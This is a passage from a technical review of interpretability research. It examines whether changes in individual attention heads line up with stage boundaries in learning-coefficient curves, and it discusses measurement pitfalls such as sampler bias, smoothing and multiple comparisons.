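Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the induction tokens separate visibly from the others, and the share of their variance along the relevant direction grows from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. The maps are less useful for dating the whole-model stages. The researchers chose the map checkpoints to match the ends of those stages, so the maps can't independently confirm when they end.

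The maps revealed a structure that nobody had described before. Spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces form a distinct group, which the researchers call the spacing fin. Tokens further out in the fin tend to have more spaces before them, which suggests that the model counts the spaces. At step 9,000 these tokens form an island on the map. The island has joined the main body at one end by step 17,500, and at both ends by the end of training.

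This last change falls in LM5, for which Hoogland and colleagues identified no new ability. It is a plausible example of development that the whole-model curve does not show, but it has not yet been traced to a single head. *Embryology* suggests that many heads may share the work but identifies no mechanism. All four runs end with a spacing fin, but in two of them no island forms along the way. Head 0:0, which attends to spaces at step 8,500 and mostly stops doing so later, would be a natural head to examine first.

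### Changes that accompany better predictions

A change in the heads is most likely to affect the loss when it lets the model predict something it previously could not. For example, in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, some heads learn to attend from a word to its syntactic parent, such as from a subject to its verb.

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models with four layers of eight heads on 21 datasets of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, using five random seeds for each size. They stopped each run at its lowest validation loss. They then measured how often a model's best head attends most strongly to the correct parent in 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences. This score rises sharply and the validation loss changes abruptly over the same limited range of dataset sizes.

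Each point on these curves is a separately trained model, plotted by dataset size rather than training time, so a sharp rise does not show when a change happens during a run. To study timing, the researchers also followed runs on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, with a checkpoint every 500 steps. The validation loss drops as the syntactic score rises if the dataset is large enough, but with too little data the model overfits early and no such drop appears.

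This head-level change coincides with a whole-model change, to within the spacing of the checkpoints. It is weaker evidence about any individual head, because the score is the best result across 32 heads and two directions of attention, and different heads could supply it at different checkpoints. Ablating the best head before and after the drop would show how much of the improvement depends on that head.

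To explain why specialization can be abrupt, Catteau and colleagues analyzed a model simple enough to solve. Each input is a sequence of random vectors with D dimensions, one of which also carries a signal, and the task is to output that vector. Head h has a single learned vector k_h. Its attention to a token x depends on

x · k_h / √D

and the model averages the outputs of its heads. In one version of the task, the signal has two parts. One part always points in the same direction, and the other flips its sign at random from one sequence to the next. A head that looks for one sign of the flipping part will miss the other, so using this part requires two heads that look for opposite signs.

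The outcome depends on α, the number of training sequences divided by D. Below a critical value, both heads learn only the constant part and attend in the same way. Above it, the heads split, and the training and test errors begin to follow different curves. The split is continuous, so the error is continuous but not smooth at the threshold. Simulations with 2,000 dimensions and ten random seeds agree with the theory. If the task has several signals of different strengths, the heads learn them from strongest to weakest, each with its own threshold.

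Under certain limits, the same quantity determines both the dataset size and the training time at which the first specialization occurs. Let m be the overlap between a head and the signal, and let C be the steepest downward curvature of the loss at m = 0. With fresh data at every step and small initial weights of size η, the overlap at first grows exponentially:

m(τ) = m(0) e^(Cτ)

Since m(0) is about η/√D, m takes roughly log(√D/η)/C to reach a noticeable size. With a fixed dataset and a penalty of strength λ on large weights, m = 0 stops being a minimum once αC exceeds λ, so the critical value of α is λ/C. Both formulas contain the factor 1/C. The exact match requires very small initial weights and a strong penalty, so it can't be used to convert a dataset size for BERT into a training step.

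Because the overlap m grows exponentially, a head can also change long before the loss does. For D = 5,000 and η = 0.001, m starts at about 0.000014. If the growth continued unchanged until m = 1, m would pass 0.1 after 79 per cent of the time needed to reach that value. The fall in loss is proportional to m² near the start, so at m = 0.1 it would be only 1 per cent of the fall at m = 1. Measuring the overlap would therefore reveal steady progress while the loss is almost flat. These figures are rough, because the approximation breaks down as m gets large.

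Grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new examples, provides another case in which heads and performance change together. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained transformers on half of the 9,409 possible additions modulo 97. The main model has four layers of eight heads and 0.82 million weights. During training, Verma measured how similarly the heads attend, using the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of heads i and j in the same layer,

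Aᵢ · Aⱼ / (‖Aᵢ‖ ‖Aⱼ‖)

averaged over all pairs and layers. A value of 1 means that the patterns are identical up to scale. Computing this and a second measure every ten steps adds only about 3 per cent to the training time, far less than sampling weights.

The average similarity rises from 0.93 to 0.995 around the jump in accuracy. The median across 50 runs rises mostly between epochs 100 and 200, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Attention weights are never negative and each sequence has only three tokens, so even heads with different functions can have fairly similar patterns, which helps explain the high starting value.

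The heads converge at the same time as the jump, but this doesn't show that their convergence causes it. With enough weight decay, networks without attention heads also grok on this task. Verma observed this in 13 of 70 runs of a plain multilayer network and 22 of 70 runs of a recurrent one.

Heads can also change as accuracy falls. In one run of 20,000 epochs, the similarity ended at about 0.99 while accuracy on new problems fell to 0.46. Of 20 other long runs, 16 kept their accuracy, so this drop is not a normal stage of training.

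### Changes while accuracy stays level

After the jump, the heads in Verma's models become different again. Their average similarity falls to about 0.88, mostly between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, while accuracy on new problems stays near its plateau. The heads' outputs also diverge. In one run, the outputs of the 32 heads formed 4 groups at epoch 160 and 24 at some point between epochs 2,000 and 5,000. A second run reached 20 groups, but a third showed no clear pattern.

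Accuracy can hardly improve once a model answers almost every problem correctly, but the loss could still fall as the model becomes more confident. The divergence might therefore correspond to a change in the loss, even though accuracy shows no corresponding change.

An intervention gives some further evidence that accuracy doesn't depend on how far the heads diverge. Verma reset two of the eight heads to random weights around the time when the heads differed most in how widely they spread their attention. Across 20 pairs of runs, this reduced the peak difference, measured as the standard deviation of the heads' attention entropies, by 0.038 on average. All the models still generalized, and their final accuracy did not change significantly.

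Verma also compared this entropy measure, but not the similarity measure, with a learning coefficient estimate at the same 11 checkpoints of one run. The correlation is 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.82, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The checkpoints are also too far apart to compare when the two measures change. The first four are at epochs 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so none falls between epochs 100 and 200, when the heads converge. Verma presents the estimate as the restricted coefficient of Wang and colleagues but labels it LLC, the usual abbreviation for the unrestricted one, so it is unclear which weights were free to vary.

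Heads can also diverge without learning anything useful. In the solvable model of Catteau and colleagues, a weak penalty on large weights creates a range of dataset sizes in which neither head has learned the flipping signal and the two differ only in how they fit random noise in the training data. The theory relies on an assumption that needs particular scrutiny in this range, but simulations with 6,000 dimensions agree with the theory. A drop in the similarity between heads is therefore not enough to show that they have specialized.

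Attention heads also change roles while performance stays steady in a much larger model. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B, an openly available language model with 1,024 attention heads, recalls 160 facts such as capital cities and film directors. They used 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model at 2.7 trillion. At each checkpoint, they worked backwards from every predicted token and kept the heads whose contribution exceeded a threshold.

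They then sorted the heads by how broadly they contribute. General heads contribute across whole sentences, while the most specialized, called answer-specific heads, contribute only to the answers of particular facts. Over training, the number of general heads rises from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. The number of active heads overall grows from 113 to 423.

The model first reaches 80 per cent accuracy on facts about places after 104 billion training tokens, and on facts about people after 293 billion. Its heads keep changing roles long after that. Between 419 billion and 838 billion tokens, the researchers counted more than 800 switches between the answer-specific and inactive categories, in both directions combined. There is no obvious corresponding change in accuracy, and the study does not compare the switches with the loss or with curvature.

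Some of this turnover may be less dramatic than the counts suggest. A head can qualify as answer-specific because of a single fact, so a small change in its contribution may move it in or out of the category. The researchers also report an overlap (intersection over union) of only about a fifth between the answer-specific heads at the last intermediate checkpoint and those in the final model. More than two thirds of training lies between those two checkpoints, so the low overlap shows that the group changes over a long period, but not that it changes quickly.

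In OLMo-7B, one head might take over a prediction from another while the answer stays the same, as with the phrase "years ago" in the two-layer model. To test this, researchers would have to ablate the old and new heads for the same fact at several checkpoints, because a list of active heads does not show whether the model could answer without them.

### Trends shared by most components

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured all 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers of Pythia-1B at each of its 154 published checkpoints. After step 512, the checkpoints are about 1,000 steps apart.

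The task was to close nested brackets of four types. Pythia-1B learns this only partly, with about 60 per cent accuracy. Using ablations and other interventions, the researchers first identified 26 components that account for most of the model's performance on the task. They then measured the shape of the loss around each component's weights on the same kind of data. They defined the loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, as the theory requires.

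For each component they computed the Fisher trace, a measure of total curvature, and the part of the learning coefficient estimate that depends on curvature:

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ ρμᵢ / (1 + ρμᵢ)

The μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher matrix, and ρ is nβ/γ. For one quadratic weight, this is the same formula as in the earlier examples. When ρ is small, the estimate is simply proportional to the trace, so the two measures carry the same information. When ρ is large, each steep direction contributes at most 1/2 and the estimate approaches a count of directions. At ρ = 1,000, the typical estimate was 58 per cent of what proportionality would give, and at ρ = 1,000,000 it was 4 per cent. (The researchers measure each weight relative to the typical size of its matrix, so these values of ρ are not comparable with the settings for the two-layer model.)

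The Fisher trace of every component falls during training, typically by a factor of 9.4, and rises again late. The curves are similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between two components. The effects of ablating the components are less alike, with a median correlation of 0.47.

Ji and colleagues then tested whether a component's curvature changes at the same time as its importance for the task. They correlated the changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for loss, the size of the weights and the training step. As a control, they compared each component's curvature with the median ablation effect of all components.

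| Measure of a component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Learning coefficient estimate at ρ = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when its output is scaled up or down | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace therefore predicts changes in the typical component almost as well as changes in the component itself. If one head's trace turns, the first check is whether the others turn too. The comparison still contains some information specific to each component, since pairing a component with another at random gives a correlation of only 0.26.

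The estimate at large ρ is more specific, but it works poorly for the components of most interest, the 26 in the bracket circuit. Its correlation with changes in ablation effect is only 0.09 for these components, compared with 0.47 for the others. Once a circuit component has formed, it seems to grow stronger mainly along directions that already matter, which increases the trace but barely changes a count of those directions. The near-perfect result in the last row is partly expected, because scaling an output slightly is a small version of removing it.

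The researchers also divided each change in a component's trace among the weights responsible for it. On average, the component's own weights account for only 21 per cent of the change, later parts of the network for 44 per cent, and earlier parts for 35 per cent. The late rise in the trace comes from the earlier parts, which change the component's input. The component's own weights alone would have lowered the trace slightly. A component's curve can therefore turn mostly because of changes elsewhere in the network, as in the earlier example with the loss u²v².

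These results link local geometry to function in a much larger model, but they do not list when transitions occur. The analysis compares changes between checkpoints and does not match turning points in single components with boundaries in a whole-model curve. It is also based on one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between the components' learning coefficient estimates and their ablation effects is 0.64 on the artificial brackets and 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

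Tracking each head separately can miss an important change, as the eight heads of the first layer show. Removing any one of them has little effect on the model's predictions, but removing all eight does far more damage than the sum of the single effects. During training, changes in the sum of their Fisher traces have a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their single ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

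## When a head-level boundary is an error of measurement

A head's learning coefficient curve can peak or dip even when the head's function has not changed. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads' estimates more than their values. But a turning point depends on which of one head's estimates at neighbouring checkpoints is larger, and those estimates may differ only slightly.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

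Most checkpoints are not local minima, and a downward slope in the loss lowers the estimate, as in the earlier example with the loss u² − 0.2u. More generally, suppose that moving a single weight by u changes the loss by cu² − gu, where c sets the curvature and g the slope. With D = 2nβc + γ, averaging over the localized posterior gives

λ̂ = nβc/D − (nβ)²g²(nβc + γ)/D²

The first term is the estimate at a minimum, and the second is an error that grows with the square of the slope. At the settings for single heads (nβ = 30 and γ = 200) and with c = 1, the estimate rises from 0.046 to 0.115 as the slope shrinks from 0.15 to zero. If the slope then grows back to 0.15, the estimate falls again, which produces a peak even though the curvature is constant.

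A head has 32,768 weights, so small slopes can add up. For weights without curvature, the error is 4.5 times the squared length of the gradient, so a gradient of length 1 would lower the head's estimate by 4.5. That would be small compared with most of the published estimates for heads, which range from about 10 to 70, but large enough to create or move a turning point. Raising γ reduces the error but also hides weights that matter only slightly.

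One can check for this error by plotting the length of the head's gradient next to the head's coefficient. If both turn at the same step, the gradient may be responsible for the turn in the coefficient. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, but that shows how strongly the weights affect the predictions, whether or not the predictions are right.

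Hoogland and colleagues speculate that their estimates were nevertheless stable because the estimator may be measuring the coefficient of some other function, for which the current weights are a critical point. If so, a stable estimate is not necessarily an estimate of the training loss's coefficient.

### Tests against known values

The estimator performed well in Lau and colleagues' peer-reviewed test on deep linear networks, including at minima that gradient descent had found. However, they compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient that any optimal setting of the weights can have, and the exact value at the point they tested could be higher.

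In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), Furman and Lau tested whether the small batches distort the result. They compared the usual sampler with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a slower method that computes each gradient on all the data and rejects some steps to correct for the step size. They used data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, generated by a network with known weights. The two samplers gave similar estimates. However, the step size was 0.00001, a hundredth of the one used for attention heads, so the result does not show that the larger steps are safe.

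*From Global to Local* provides a stricter test because it uses linear networks whose exact coefficients are known at more than one kind of minimum. The usual sampler was accurate at less degenerate minima, but its estimates were too low and more scattered at the most degenerate ones, and larger steps there mainly made more runs fail. If attention heads behave similarly, the error changes as a head becomes more degenerate, which makes a real fall in the head's coefficient look larger than it is.

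A variant called RMSProp-preconditioned sampling, which adapts the step size to each weight's recent gradients, worked and ranked the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes. The ranking matters if only the order of the estimates is trustworthy. However, this variant overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate minima.

The same paper includes an experiment on one attention head in a four-layer language model, with the same dimensions as the heads in the two-layer model. The researchers drew its curve with four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, a range that includes the 0.001 used by Wang and colleagues. Only the adaptive sampler gave consistent curves across these step sizes. When the steps were too large, it returned no number, but the usual sampler could return a plausible wrong value without warning. This is the most direct evidence that a head's curve can mislead,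 although it comes from a single head whose true curve nobody knows.

### Samplers that fail at some checkpoints

Hoogland and colleagues recommend plotting the running estimate against the number of sampling steps, which reveals three common failures. If the step size is too large, the estimate explodes. If it is too small, the estimate is still changing when the chain ends. The plot also shows when a chain has escaped to weights with a lower loss.

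They also warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. This is a particular danger for boundaries because if the sampler works after step 5,000 but not before, the curve will change at step 5,000 even if the head does not.

An escape can also make a real transition appear at the wrong time. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled around known critical points of a very small network. At points with a higher loss, a badly chosen step size could make the sampler jump to a configuration with a lower loss. Smaller steps helped but required longer chains. If this happens at checkpoints shortly before a transition, the sampler reaches the new configuration before training does, and the curve changes too early. The researchers chose the step size by hand for each group of critical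 points with a similar loss, which would be a lot of work for 16 heads at every checkpoint.

### Dates that depend on the settings

When Wang and colleagues remeasured the language model with new settings, its third stage began about 1,000 steps earlier on some kinds of text and flattened on others. They attribute these changes mainly to a higher nβ.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the localization strength and the number of chains had also changed. The new settings were also the same for every kind of text, so they alone cannot explain why the stage moved on some kinds and flattened on others.

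A difference of 1,000 steps between a whole-model boundary in one study and a head's turning point in another may therefore not reflect a real difference in timing. Comparisons between heads are safer when the settings are identical, as they are for the two induction heads, whose peaks on code are several thousand steps apart. The settings could still affect the two heads differently, but to explain that gap, the difference in their effects would have to be much larger than the shift they caused in the third stage.

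Smoothing also changes the measured date of a transition, because it shifts an uneven peak towards its gentler side. If a curve rises by 4 units per doubling of the step count until step 10,000 and then falls by 1 unit per doubling, a moving average half a doubling wide puts the peak at about step 11,100. A peak with the opposite shape would shift the other way, so two heads that peak at the same step could appear to peak about 2,000 steps apart.

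### Late noise and reused seeds

Noise causes more false turning points where the true curve is nearly level. The whole-model coefficient of the language model rises by 8.6 per doubling in LM4 but by only 1.1 in LM5. Suppose that checkpoints are a tenth of a doubling apart and that each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two neighbouring estimates would be in the wrong order 11 per cent of the time in LM4 and 44 per cent of the time in LM5. Smoothing removes most of these reversals, but false boundaries are still most likely in the late part of the curve.

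Hoogland and colleagues reused the same random seed at every checkpoint to reduce such noise. In the regression model, using a new seed at each checkpoint gave a curve with the same overall shape but more noise, mostly towards the end of training.

Reusing a seed makes a curve smoother without making it more accurate. Any bias from the step size or from γ remains, and so does the error from the particular set of batches. The batch error can change slowly as the weights change, which may produce a smooth hump that is harder to recognize as an error than a jagged line. If all the heads share the same batches, the hump may even appear in all of them together. Computing the whole curve several times, with a different seed each time, would reveal this error.

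### How many curves turn by chance

Even accurate curves can mislead if there are enough of them. Each of the 16 heads in the two-layer model has three curves, one on the training text, one on code and one against a one-layer model, for a total of 48. Measuring each head on all thirteen text collections would produce 208 curves.

Suppose someone is looking for heads that change at the stage boundary at step 8,500, and accepts any turning point within 10 per cent of that step. Suppose also that each head's curve has two turning points, placed randomly and independently on a logarithmic axis from step 900 to step 50,000. The accepted range covers 5 per cent of that axis.

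| Curves examined | Expected number that turn in the range | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 81% |
| 48 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 208 | 20 | Almost 100% |

Finding one head whose curve turns near a given boundary is therefore no evidence of a connection, unless the researcher named the head in advance. Many such heads are better evidence, because in this example five or more of the 16 curves would turn in the range by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The coefficients of the multigram heads, at least eleven in each run, begin to fall after LM2 in all four runs, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the calculation assumes that the curves are independent, and a shared error could make many of them turn at once.

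The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each curve as the number of curves grows. With 208 curves, keeping the total chance of a false match at 5 per cent would require an accepted range only about four steps wide around step 8,500, and nobody can date a turning point that precisely. A search on this scale can suggest which heads to examine, but a match in timing cannot confirm any of them.

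A second training run helps much more. If a researcher finds a match in one run and predicts the same match for the corresponding head in a second run, the chance of a false match in the new run returns to 10 per cent.

### Movement without a transition

An informal test posted on a forum in 2026 measured how much the coefficient changes when no transition occurs. The network has one hidden layer and no attention heads, and it has to pass sparse features (inputs that are mostly zero) through a two-dimensional bottleneck. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. The expected transition is a jump from about 1.81 to 2 in the effective rank of the weight matrix, a measure of how many directions the matrix uses.

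Of 20 runs that differed only in their seed, about a quarter showed a plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points, but this comparison is based on about five runs. With a sample of 20, the true share of runs that jump could be roughly 10 to 50 per cent.

The test then varied feature sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represents exactly two features, so it has no superposition and makes no such transition. Its coefficient still drifted about three times as much as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. A large change in the coefficient is therefore weak evidence of a transition, at least in this network.

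Even where the jump occurred, the network began to represent the features early, around step 700, before the coefficient rose. The rise was real, but it accompanied the later jump in rank, so anyone relying on it would have dated the features' emergence too late.

The test is limited as evidence about attention heads because it measured the coefficient of the whole network, and the network is tiny. Drift is also different from a boundary, since a curve can rise a long way without turning. Changing the sparsity changes the loss function, so the amounts of drift may not be comparable across sparsity levels. The test also did not separate real changes in the loss from sampling errors.

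Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, on the same kind of toy problem, as showing that transitions appear as sudden changes in the estimated coefficient. The findings here are compatible with that work if other things besides transitions also change the coefficient.

### Checking a boundary

Before looking at the curves, researchers should write down which head they expect to change, on what data, in which direction and within what range of steps. They should also fix the smoothing and tolerance. Wang and colleagues did part of this when they predicted that induction heads would have higher coefficients on code. They present the staggered peaks of the two induction heads as a bonus finding, so predicting the order of the peaks in a new run would be a useful test.

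The next step is to repeat the measurement with new sampler seeds to test for noise, and with new values of the step size, nβ and γ to test for bias. In the four-layer model, each curve for a single head took about 15 minutes on a TPU chip, so four step sizes for 16 heads would take 16 hours, which is practical for small models. The result should then be a range of training steps instead of a single one.

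Requiring a boundary to appear in every repeat would reject too many real ones. Suppose that a single curve shows a false boundary in the chosen range 10 per cent of the time and a real one 80 per cent of the time. With three independent repeats, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False boundary accepted | Real boundary accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One curve | 10% | 80% |
| All three curves | 0.1% | 51% |
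| At least two of three | 2.8% | 90% |

Accepting a boundary that appears in two of three curves reduces both kinds of error. But repeats that share a bias are not independent, so changing only the seed is not enough.

New training runs test whether the change is typical. A boundary that is missing from a second run may still be real in the first, especially if the second run never developed a corresponding head.

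Researchers also need cases in which they expect no change. The simplest is to estimate a head's coefficient fifty times at one checkpoint, with different seeds, and treat the estimates as a curve over training. The head is identical throughout, so every boundary that the rule finds is false. This control overstates the noise in curves with reused seeds, and it cannot reveal a bias that varies over training. Other heads are more useful for detecting such a bias. If an induction head's coefficient on code changes direction at the same step as the multigram heads' coefficients, the cause is probably something the heads share.

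A boundary that passes these tests still needs confirmation from a method with different weaknesses, such as ablation or path patching. For the staggered induction heads, one control is to ablate a multigram head, which should not move the fall in the in-context learning score. Researchers should also try more than one replacement for the head's output, since the choice can create or remove a peak, as it did for head 1:3. If ablation has no effect, the boundary may still be real, because other heads may compensate for the missing one.

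The last step is to estimate how large a local change the whole-model measurement could have detected. This guards against wrongly dismissing a head's boundary because the whole-model curve shows nothing there. In the regression model, estimates with different seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2. If the errors are independent, comparing one estimate from before a sudden change with one from after it would detect the change 80 per cent of the time only if the coefficient moved by about 17. Averaging ten estimates on each side lowers this threshold to about 5.

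Those figures apply to a sudden step in a flat curve. On a rising curve, one head's turn usually produces only a bend. During LM2, for example, a head would have to lower the total slope by nearly 7.9 per doubling to produce a boundary. Researchers could account for both the noise and the boundary rule with a simulation that adds artificial bends of increasing size to the measured whole-model curve, applies the rule each time, and records the smallest bend the rule usually finds.
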